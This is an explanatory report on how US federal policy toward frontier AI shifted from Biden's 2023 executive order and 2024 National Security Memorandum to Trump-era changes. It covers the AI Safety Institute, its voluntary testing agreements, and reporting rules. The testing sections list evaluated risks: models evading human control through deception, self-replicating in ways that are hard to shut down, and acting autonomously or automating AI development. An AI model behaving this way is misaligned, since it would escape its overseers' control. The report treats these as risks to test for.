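# The shift in US federal treatment of frontier AI, from the 2024 National Security Memorandum to 2025

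## Background: the federal bodies, the idea of takeoff, and how beliefs differ from priorities

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems near the best performance of their day, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In 2023 the US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute to test them. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI that October. On October 24, 2024, he signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, NSM-25, which made the institute the companies' main government contact for testing. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and rewrote its mandate. In autumn 2026 it took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).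 By then Trump's Commerce Department was reviewing the leading companies' new models before release.

The 2025 shift has two broad explanations. Trump's officials may have expected slower or less dramatic progress in AI than Biden's officials did. Or they may have expected much the same progress but had different priorities, such as lighter rules and a longer lead over China. A mixture is also possible, and many official acts fit either explanation equally well.

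### The federal bodies

AI policy begins in the White House, where the president can appoint advisers without Senate approval and decide how much influence they have. In December 2024 Trump, then president-elect, chose the venture capitalist David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, according to Lai and Lowenkron's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). This kind of "czar" does not run a department. Sacks announced in March 2026 that he was leaving the post to co-chair an advisory council on science and technology, according to Reuters. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose name uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief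 of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026).

The National Security Council coordinates the departments when AI policy involves defense or intelligence. Congress created the council in 1947, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*. It advises the president on how domestic, foreign and military policy fit together, as Pompilio explained in *Trump Releases Memo on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025). By law its members are the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, according to the Belfer Center. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise it without a vote.

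The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, is responsible for testing frontier models. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards that industry mostly adopts by choice. It cannot make a company hand over a model, so the AI Safety Institute relied on voluntary agreements with developers, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Commerce also licenses exports of advanced chips through its Bureau of Industry and Security, so one cabinet secretary is responsible both for testing American models and for deciding which foreign buyers may have American chips.

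Some tests require classified information that Commerce does not hold. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, knows how states carry out cyberattacks. The Energy Department runs some of the country's largest supercomputers and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Both administrations drew on this expertise. Biden told the institute to work with the NSA's AI Security Center on classified cyber tests, according to CSIS. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the secretaries of defense and energy, the intelligence director, and the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to help willing companies protect their models from theft.

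### Executive orders and national security memoranda

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to officials of the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. An order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021, a primer for Congress). Under a procedure dating from 1962, the White House budget office circulates a draft to the agencies, and the draft then goes to the Justice Department for legal review. The wording commonly goes through at least three drafts and three rounds of comments, and the president seldom takes part at that stage.

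An order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office. A successor can revoke it immediately by signing a new order, without consulting Congress, unless Congress has written the policy into law. Richards gives the example of a requirement that federal contractors tell workers they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001 and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Other kinds of policy last longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* points out that how easily a new president can reverse a policy depends on whether officials made it by order, by agency statement or by formal rule. Removing a formal rule usually takes a new round of public notice and comment.

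A national security memorandum is a similar instruction limited to national security. Most presidents rename the series. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump's are National Security Presidential Memoranda, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). Some are papers for discussion among senior advisers, and others set policy. Many stay secret for years or decades. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* notes that such a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order. A later president can replace or rescind it in the same way. Otherwise it can stay in force for decades. Trump rescinded a 1990 directive on the security of government systems only in June 2026, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National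 Security Systems*.

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order through Executive Order 14148, as he reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Order 14148 also gave the national security adviser 45 days, until early March 2025, to review every Biden national security memorandum and recommend which to rescind, according to the bill-tracking site LegisTrack. But Biden's AI memorandum, NSM-25, stayed formally in force until June 5, 2026, when Trump rescinded it and replaced it with NSPM-11.

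Neither date is good evidence of what anyone expected from AI. Revoking an order takes only a signature, and Trump revoked the AI order along with dozens of unrelated ones in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which opens with diversity programs, inflation and the border. The memorandum's survival is just as hard to interpret, since a president may leave a document in place because he agrees with it or because nobody has got around to revoking it.

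### Four beliefs about powerful AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do, but people use the term loosely. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, traces the term to 1997, when it was used as a contrast to "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules in one narrow field. Companies such as OpenAI revived it in the 2010s, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits in an agreement. That profit target and human-level ability could be reached years apart, so two officials who both expect AGI by 2028 may mean different things.

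Debates about AGI tend to run four beliefs together:

- Timelines: when AI will reach a given level of capability, such as AGI.
- Takeoff speed: how long AI will then need to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, a slow one years or decades.
- Concentration: whether one developer, or one country, will pull so far ahead that the others cannot catch up.
- Danger: how much harm such systems will do, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their operators' wishes.

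When Trump's officials took over, opinions on AGI timelines differed widely. Some company leaders said AGI could arrive in as little as two years. In a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, which the AI Now Institute cites, 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved enormously since then, but many experts in early 2025 shared the view that timelines were long.

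The usual argument for a fast takeoff rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build better ones, which then do that research faster. Suppose that one generation of AI takes 12 months to build and that each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next ones would take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, and even an endless series would fit within 24 months. If each generation needs twice as much research as the one before, every generation would take 12 months. If each needs three times as much, the next two would take 18 and 27 months. People who agree that AI will speed up research can therefore disagree about takeoff, depending on how quickly they think the remaining problems get harder and how much they expect scarce chips or slow experiments to delay progress.

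These beliefs also vary independently. Someone can expect AGI within two years but a takeoff lasting decades, or AGI in 2045 and a takeoff lasting weeks. A fast takeoff makes it more likely that one developer pulls far ahead, because most of the progress might happen within a lead of a few months, but rivals could still steal the leading model or train a copy on its answers. Beliefs about danger are separate too. A person who expects a fast takeoff with a single winner may welcome it, as long as the winner is American. A person who expects no takeoff may still want the government to test models, because a model well short of AGI can help an attacker break into a power company's network. Supporting or cutting back on testing is therefore only weak evidence of whether someone expects a fast takeoff.

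### Why a policy does not reveal a belief

People often infer what a government believes from what it does. In March 2025, the New York Times published *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Ezra Klein's interview with the former Biden adviser Ben Buchanan. In a discussion of the interview under the same title on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that the government clearly knew no such thing, because a government that grasped the stakes would already have nationalized or banned AGI development. This inference holds only if every government that shared the commenter's forecast would also agree with the commenter about the benefits and drawbacks of a ban.

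A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the difference between beliefs and priorities. Suppose a government assigns probability p to a fast takeoff, which would do 100 units of harm without safeguards and none with them. The expected benefit of safeguards is then p × 100. Let c be the burden of safeguards as the government sees it, covering money, delay and political trouble. The government adopts safeguards if p × 100 is greater than c.

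Government A thinks a fast takeoff is fairly likely (p = 0.2) and the drawbacks of safeguards are small (c = 5). It adopts safeguards because their expected benefit, 20, is greater than 5. Government B has the same forecast but puts the drawbacks at 30, because it dislikes regulation or fears losing ground to a competitor, so it declines. Government C agrees with A about the drawbacks (c = 5) but thinks a fast takeoff is improbable (p = 0.02). This reduces the expected benefit to 2, so C also declines. B and C have adopted the same policy, B because of its priorities and C because of its beliefs, and an observer couldn't tell from the policy alone which reason each government had.

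A second decision can separate them. Suppose each government must also choose whether to let its companies sell advanced AI chips to a rival country. Denying the chips costs 10 units in lost sales and is worth p × 100, since the chips matter most if a fast takeoff is coming.

| Government | p | c | p × 100 | Safeguards | Chips for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 5 | 20 | Adopts (20 > 5) | Denies (20 > 10) |
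| B | 0.2 | 30 | 20 | Declines (20 < 30) | Denies (20 > 10) |
| C | 0.02 | 5 | 2 | Declines (2 < 5) | Sells (2 < 10) |

An outsider sees the choices and has to infer the numbers. B gives up 10 units of sales, so its p must be above 0.1. It also declines safeguards, so its c must be greater than p × 100, and therefore greater than 10. Together, these choices show that B finds safeguards expensive. C's choices reveal less. C sells the chips, so its p is below 0.1, and it declines safeguards, so its c is greater than p × 100, but that could mean 5 or 50. A low p is enough to explain both choices, though C might have declined safeguards even with a higher p.

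### Where the test breaks down

The calculation assumes that every government values lost sales at 10. Suppose government D shares B's forecast and dislike of safeguards but values the sales at 25, perhaps because its chip companies are politically well connected. D compares 20 with 25 and sells. From outside, D looks the same as C, though it thinks a fast takeoff is ten times more likely than C does.

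Governments also deny chips for reasons unrelated to takeoff. If C values keeping the chips out of the rival's weapons at 15, denial is worth 17 to it, and it denies them just as B does. When the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, its written justification centered on the Chinese military, as CSIS recounts. The administration said little in public about the wider importance of frontier AI until the 2024 memorandum. Conversely, an official who takes fast takeoff seriously might sell chips, hoping to keep the rival dependent on American suppliers.

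Using the figure of 100 for every government also assumes that they agree about the danger. Suppose government E shares A's forecast (p = 0.2) and A's view of costs (c = 5) but thinks a fast takeoff would do only 20 units of harm. Its expected benefit from safeguards is 4, below the cost of 5, so it declines them. If it puts the same low value on denying chips, it sells them too. E, like C, differs from A in its beliefs, but it agrees with A about speed, so it would be wrong to conclude from E's conduct that it expected a slow takeoff. Views about concentration matter in the same way, because denying chips achieves little if the rival will catch up regardless.

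The perceived cost of safeguards can also depend on the forecast. Scott Kupor, co-chair of Trump's AI task force, argued in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) that rigid legislation could become obsolete almost at once and have unintended effects. For someone who reasons this way, faster progress makes fixed rules look worse, so p and c rise together. Such a person could favor light regulation while expecting very fast progress, or even because they expect it.

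The greatest difficulty in saying what a government believes is that it consists of many people. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that "the government" is too large and diffuse to know anything complicated, since some officials understand the subject well and others would not know where to start. Reporting from inside the Trump administration supports this. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win, but Curi found that officials differed on oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews at Commerce, while Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, were wary of anything that might slow development. Policy can therefore shift because one camp gains influence with the president, even if no official has revised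 a forecast. The beliefs worth tracing are those that named people held when they helped make the decision.

### Kinds of evidence

Official texts (orders, memoranda, mandates and action plans) are the easiest evidence to find. They bind agencies and show what a president was willing to sign. They are less reliable as a record of belief, because many offices bargain over the wording and part of the reasoning may be secret. For example, Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11. Changes between successive texts can reveal more than any one text, particularly where officials removed a named risk or kept one they could easily have dropped.

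Officials' own statements are better evidence of what individuals think, especially when they include a date, a probability or a mechanism. But officials also speak with audiences in mind, and CSIS counted four for Biden's memorandum: federal agencies, AI companies, allies and adversaries. Speakers can also benefit from warning that AGI is near. The AI Now Institute argues that such warnings attract investment and give governments a reason to back domestic companies in a race, and that officials under both presidents acted as the industry's enablers. A statement is stronger evidence if it goes against the speaker's interests, or if the speaker made it before taking office and repeated it afterwards.

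A government's actions are harder to fake than its statements when they require a sacrifice, such as giving up export revenue or moving scarce technical staff into testing. As the worked example shows, one action can serve several purposes at once, so several actions together narrow the possible explanations more than any one does.

The most useful evidence is how officials react to new events. Suppose a newly tested model alarms everyone, and both B and C raise their estimate of p to 0.25. C now compares 25 with 5 and adopts safeguards, while B compares 25 with 30 and still declines. A government that reverses itself after such an event, under the same president, is therefore more likely to have declined safeguards earlier because of its expectations. This inference requires the perceived drawbacks of safeguards to stay the same. If voters grow anxious about AI, as Curi reports that Americans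 have, or if companies begin asking for reviews, B might lower its estimate of those drawbacks from 30 to 20 and adopt safeguards too. The timing of a reversal, and the reasons officials gave for it in the weeks around the event, help show whether the forecast or the politics changed.

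## October 2023 to October 2024: the Biden order and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It covered subjects as varied as hiring, civil rights and health care. For companies building frontier models, the most important part was Section 4.2, which required them to report to the Commerce Department on their largest models. Days after the order, Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute, which could test models only if their developers agreed. A separate Commerce office ran the mandatory reporting.

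### Which models the order covered

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models with both useful and harmful uses. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, defined them as models trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, that work across a wide range of contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they did.

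The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. Safeguards did not exempt a model that had the underlying capability, such as one that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refused to. The third example most naturally describes the model's own behavior, so the White House was already treating loss of control over AI as a security risk in 2023.

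A developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will have these abilities, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce could work out better criteria. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, though actual training is slower.

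The computing threshold was set for the next generation of models. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public conversation in July 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said that training most models then on the market had taken up to about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. She also noted that some smaller models were beating larger ones on science tests, so the institute would watch for new capabilities as well as size. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) similarly objected that computing thresholds could miss capable models, and added that they could burden open-source projects.

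### What developers had to report

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring three kinds of information:

- Training: current and planned training of these models, and how the company protected it from attack.
- Model weights: who owned and held the weights (the parameters of the finished model, which anyone who steals them can run), and how the company secured them.
- Safety tests: the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done about them.

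Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, but only if the company had run those tests.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said in an interview published by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies had to meet that bar. The reports required under Section 4.2 could help officials judge whether a company had met it, but the section did not let Commerce stop a training run or forbid a release if the company had not.

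Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that helps presidents make sure industry can supply the country's defense and lets the government demand information from companies. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which already held this power by delegation, sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September, it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would declare any covered training or clusters planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions.

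The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. The quarterly reporting system was still a proposal in late October 2024. By then, developers had told the government about their red-team results, training plans and large clusters, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

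### The institute inside NIST

Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the AI Safety Institute in Britain in November 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety. It was meant to help the Commerce Department carry out its duties under the Biden order, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House National Economic Council, where she had helped write the order. Her head of safety was Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. The institute also established a presence in the San Francisco area, near the leading developers.

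The AI Safety Institute had little money. Congress cut NIST's total budget by about 10 percent in fiscal 2024, from $1.63 billion to $1.46 billion, and its research funding from $890 million to $857 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) listed up to $10 million of that research money for the new institute. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told Congress that the agency was spending $6 million on the institute and that continuing at that level would be "very, very tough" (FedScoop, *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*). Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly for CSIS, estimated that Britain's equivalent had about £50 million ($65 million) a year.

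More than 80 organizations, companies and universities asked Congress in April 2024 to fully fund NIST's AI work, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) supported NIST's request for another $47.7 million and warned that continued underfunding would force the agency to choose between employees' safety and its core research. Congress set the budget and the administration had asked for more, so the small amount is poor evidence of how seriously Biden's officials took frontier AI.

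Raimondo published the institute's strategy on May 21, 2024. Kelly described its work as testing models before release, writing guidance for developers, and doing research. Few government bodies do all three, but Kelly said the institute combined them because even developers often could not explain their models' behavior, so testers needed new research and the guidance would need frequent revision. In July the institute issued draft guidance on preventing deliberate misuse of dual-use foundation models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices.

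A consortium of about 280 outside members, created in February 2024, advised the institute. Its members included frontier developers, universities, civil society groups, and companies in fields such as health care and finance. It had task forces on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards. NIST has long used such consortia to draw on outside expertise.

Kelly presented the institute's inability to compel companies or block a release as an advantage. She said the institute needed to be "nimble" because the field changed so quickly, and that companies had their own reasons to cooperate, since a serious accident could put customers off AI. Allen suggested that buyers could add pressure, for example if a bank asked the seller of an AI system whether it followed the institute's guidance, and Kelly agreed. This reasoning is weaker for failures that customers wouldn't notice, such as when a model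 serves them well but also helps someone else make a weapon.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2024 Kelly said that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with the institute on testing. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, formalized this in memoranda of understanding, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced on August 29. The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release.

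Access before release gives a developer time to fix a problem before the public can exploit it. With continued access after release, testers can study the model people are actually using, including any weaknesses that a short test missed. The agreements also provided for joint research on measuring capabilities and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

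FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that these arrangements went further than the safety commitments 16 companies had already made to the Biden administration, because they let the government review models directly. They were still not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). NIST's announcement mentioned no minimum testing period and no duty to act on the institute's suggestions, and a company could still release its model if it disliked the findings.

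The institute completed its first pre-deployment test by late October, around the time that Biden's national security memorandum confirmed its central role in testing.

### The international network

The United States and Britain agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would test models together, according to MeriTalk. On May 21, as an AI summit opened in Seoul, Raimondo announced plans for a wider network of institutes, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Ten countries and the European Union backed the idea at the summit.

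Earlier summits had mainly brought together leaders and ministers. Kelly wanted the network to "bring the nerds together", so that technical staff could share methods and avoid repeating one another's work. Britain had already publicly released its testing software, Inspect. Canadian researchers were strong on reducing risks, and Singapore was strong on detecting AI-generated content. Kelly also hoped that members would test some models jointly, especially open-source ones. The network's first meeting was due in San Francisco in November 2024.

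The network's members had different legal powers. The EU's AI Office was responsible for enforcing the AI Act, a binding law, while the American institute could only advise. Allen gave a commercial reason for cooperating anyway. If Europe required a safety score of 10 and the United States only 5, an American company could plan for both as long as the two governments measured safety in the same way. Otherwise, it would need separate tests and compliance staff for each market. An official who expected slow progress in AI could support the network for this reason alone.

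### Which risks officials named

The risks officials named changed little over the year. Kelly said the draft guidance on misuse dealt with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and fabricated depictions of events. Commerce's proposed rule also included self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself and spread. Such a model may be hard to shut down, but copying itself does not make it more capable.

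The order's definition of a dangerous model and its list of reportable tests did not mention AI automating AI research, the basis of recursive self-improvement. Commerce's explanation of its proposed rule did not mention it either, and Kelly did not bring it up in her conversation with Allen. Allen described a leading programmer who had gone within a year from finding AI tools of little use to relying on them all day. Kelly called this a sign of AI's "huge possibility" and went on to talk about drug discovery, and neither of them asked how such tools might affect the pace of AI research.

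Biden's officials expected rapid progress to continue. Kelly said so, and warned that guidance correct in July might be out of date in six months. The order required the Energy Department to build tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI's abilities as well as existing systems. But continued rapid progress is a much weaker forecast than a fast takeoff. Officials may have discussed takeoff in private, but these documents did not forecast one, so Trump's officials could later reject everything in them without contradicting such a forecast.

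### Objections that the order went too far

Republicans in Congress challenged the order's legal basis within weeks. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent because he had invoked it to require AI reports but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Twenty state attorneys general wrote to Raimondo that the act allows presidents to promote production, not to regulate a new technology.

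Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, made the fullest legal case at a March 2024 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). He argued that the country had no shortage of AI for the act to remedy, that reports would not increase production, and that a president could not use the act to preempt Congress, which was considering 28 bills on AI. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, added that emergency powers over AI would have no natural end because AI was not going away.

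Commerce answered the legal objection in its September proposal by noting that the act specifically allows the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. It argued that makers of aircraft, missiles and security software were beginning to build AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models were reliable and well protected. Officials also had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons, it said. Under the wording Commerce quoted, the power to conduct such studies does not depend on a shortage, which weakens Chilson's first point. The argument is less convincing for permanent quarterly reports on matters such as biological weapons, which look more like safety oversight than a study of industrial capacity. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, replied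 to the complaint about Congress by saying Biden had turned to the act because Congress had failed to legislate.

Some critics overstated what companies had to do. Mace spoke of firms handing over their secrets "on a daily basis", though the order required only "ongoing" reporting and Commerce later proposed quarterly reports. The order required developers to report the results of their own red-teaming, but Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said they would have to submit to red-teaming run by the government.

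Mace's concern about security was harder to dismiss, because a government file on every frontier model and large cluster would help spies find targets. Hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. The Commerce Department promised to keep the reports confidential, as the act requires, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked for an exemption from freedom-of-information requests. But these protections only limit what officials may disclose, so they would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the file.

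Business groups also objected to the burden. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called the proposed reports red tape that would deter innovation. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order as a whole placed complex burdens on small businesses. The reporting duty was unlikely to affect small businesses, since Commerce expected it to apply only to well-funded technology companies. Kelly's general reply to such complaints was that people adopt technology they trust, so safety work would help the industry grow.

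### Objections that it did too little

Other critics thought the government was relying too heavily on what companies chose to tell it. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, asked Commerce to expand the quarterly reports so that they gave a more accurate picture of red-team results. He also wanted a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, likewise asked in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* for a voluntary reporting channel for staff and outside parties. Such channels would let Commerce check a company's account against what its employees had seen.

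Turner Lee wanted Congress to put the order's policies into law. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order at the White House, told TIME that legislation would make AI policy more stable. Republicans had already promised to repeal the order in their July 2024 platform, saying that it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas", according to Fortune (2024). These reasons concern regulation's effect on innovation and the politics behind it, not how fast AI would advance. The pledge therefore fits a difference in priorities better than a difference in expectations, though a campaign platform is unlikely to include a forecast anyway.

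Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research group, replied that voters in both parties wanted safety legislation. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to a race to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME noted that repealing the order might have little immediate effect on national security, because most leading developers had also promised at Seoul to share safety information with governments voluntarily. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, reached a month later, were also voluntary, so repeal would not end them, but either company could stop cooperating at any time.

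## October 2024: what the National Security Memorandum ordered

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. The 2023 executive order had required his staff to prepare it. The public part, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives federal agencies more than 80 mandatory tasks, according to a count by Zach Shaw of the Institute for Law & AI in *The National Security Memo on AI* (2025). It places no duties on private companies.

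Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum that morning at the National Defense University (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). He called it the country's first strategy for using AI and managing its risks in national security.

### Three objectives and the definition of a frontier model

Biden set the government three objectives:

- Lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", partly by supporting American industry and partly by assessing the risks of its models.
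- Use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards for safety and civil rights.
- Build a stable international framework for governing AI, together with allies and partners.

CSIS pointed out that the memorandum is almost entirely about frontier models, whereas the 2023 order also dealt with older kinds of AI. Officials told CSIS that early strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space had inspired them. CSIS gave the example of NSC-68, a 1950 paper that recommended a massive arms buildup in response to the Soviet nuclear program. Biden's memorandum contains nothing on that scale, but the comparison suggests how important the officials thought AI would become.

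The memorandum defines a frontier model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability. The 2023 order had used a fixed threshold of computing power, which more models exceed each year as chips get cheaper. Under the new definition, older models drop out of the category as better ones appear. A developer could dispute whether its model was "near" the cutting edge, but had little reason to because all the testing was voluntary.

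### How section 3.3 divided the testing

Section 3.3 made the AI Safety Institute the government's "primary" point of contact for companies on testing models before and after release. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), a senior official called the memorandum "a formal charter" for the institute. The charter was weak because Congress had not established the institute by law and any later president could withdraw the memorandum.

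Biden told the Commerce Department to build a lasting ability to lead unclassified tests of frontier models before release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". The memorandum does not define system autonomy, but in context it means a model's ability to take harmful or unsanctioned actions without human direction. Where appropriate, testers would also look at risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights, including bias.

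The institute's tests concerned what a model might allow anyone to do. The military and intelligence agencies each kept the job of judging whether they should use a particular AI system.

Other agencies would run tests that required classified information. The National Security Agency, through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop the ability to test quickly, in classified settings, how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department also had 120 days to "seek to develop" tests for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department led all testing of nuclear risk, including unclassified tests.

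Classified tests can find dangers that public ones miss, Caleb Withers wrote in *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He noted that governments hold specialized data that can make a model much more capable in fields such as weapons design, and that an adversary might train a model on its own data of this kind. The Energy Department therefore had to test models as it received them and, where appropriate, after extra training or other changes that might improve their performance. It had to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving the model at the right level of classification.

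The memorandum split responsibility for testing chemical and biological risks. The institute would lead the unclassified tests. Biden told the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute to write a joint plan for the classified tests. The plan had to include ways of preventing other countries from mistaking the tests for a weapons program, since testers might ask a model to help design a pathogen to find out whether it can. Biden also gave the Energy Department 270 days to set up a pilot project with the expertise and facilities to run classified tests.

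All agencies that tested AI systems had to share their results with the institute within 30 days. If any of them concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The memorandum gave nobody the power to enforce the recommendations.

### The tests of two models

The institute's most specific task was to "pursue" voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days. The tests had to assess whether each model could:

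- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.

The institute could add other risks. It would then share its findings with the national security adviser, other agencies and the developer.

The requirement was modest. The institute already had access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements from August 2024, so testing one model from each would be enough. The task also depended on "private sector cooperation", so the institute could arguably comply by asking for models even if every company refused.

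By the same date the institute had to publish guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities, preventing misuse and checking that safeguards worked. It also had to develop or recommend ways of measuring general abilities in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning. Withers welcomed this broader work. He thought the main weakness of existing models was losing track of long tasks, and that fixing it could transform fields from hacking to military research. A test limited to questions about weapons might miss such an improvement.

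### Deadlines that fell to the next president

Biden left office on January 20, 2025, 88 days after he signed the memorandum. The memorandum gives its main deadlines in days, and the table converts them to dates.

| Deadline | Days | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 23, 2024 | 30 | Pentagon and the director of national intelligence | Set up a working group on buying AI |
| December 8, 2024 | 45 | Chief AI officers of national security agencies | Form a coordination group |
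| January 22, 2025 | 90 | National Security Council staff and the intelligence director's office | Review intelligence priorities for threats to American AI |
| February 21, 2025 | 120 | NSA | Develop classified cyber tests |
| February 21, 2025 | 120 | Energy Department | Seek to develop nuclear and radiological tests |
| April 22, 2025 | 180 | AI Safety Institute | Pursue tests of at least two models; issue guidance; develop or recommend benchmarks |
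| April 22, 2025 | 180 | Energy Department | Complete its first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model |
| May 22, 2025 | 210 | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan classified chemical and biological tests |
| July 21, 2025 | 270 | AI Safety Institute and Energy Department | Send the president their first reports on test results |
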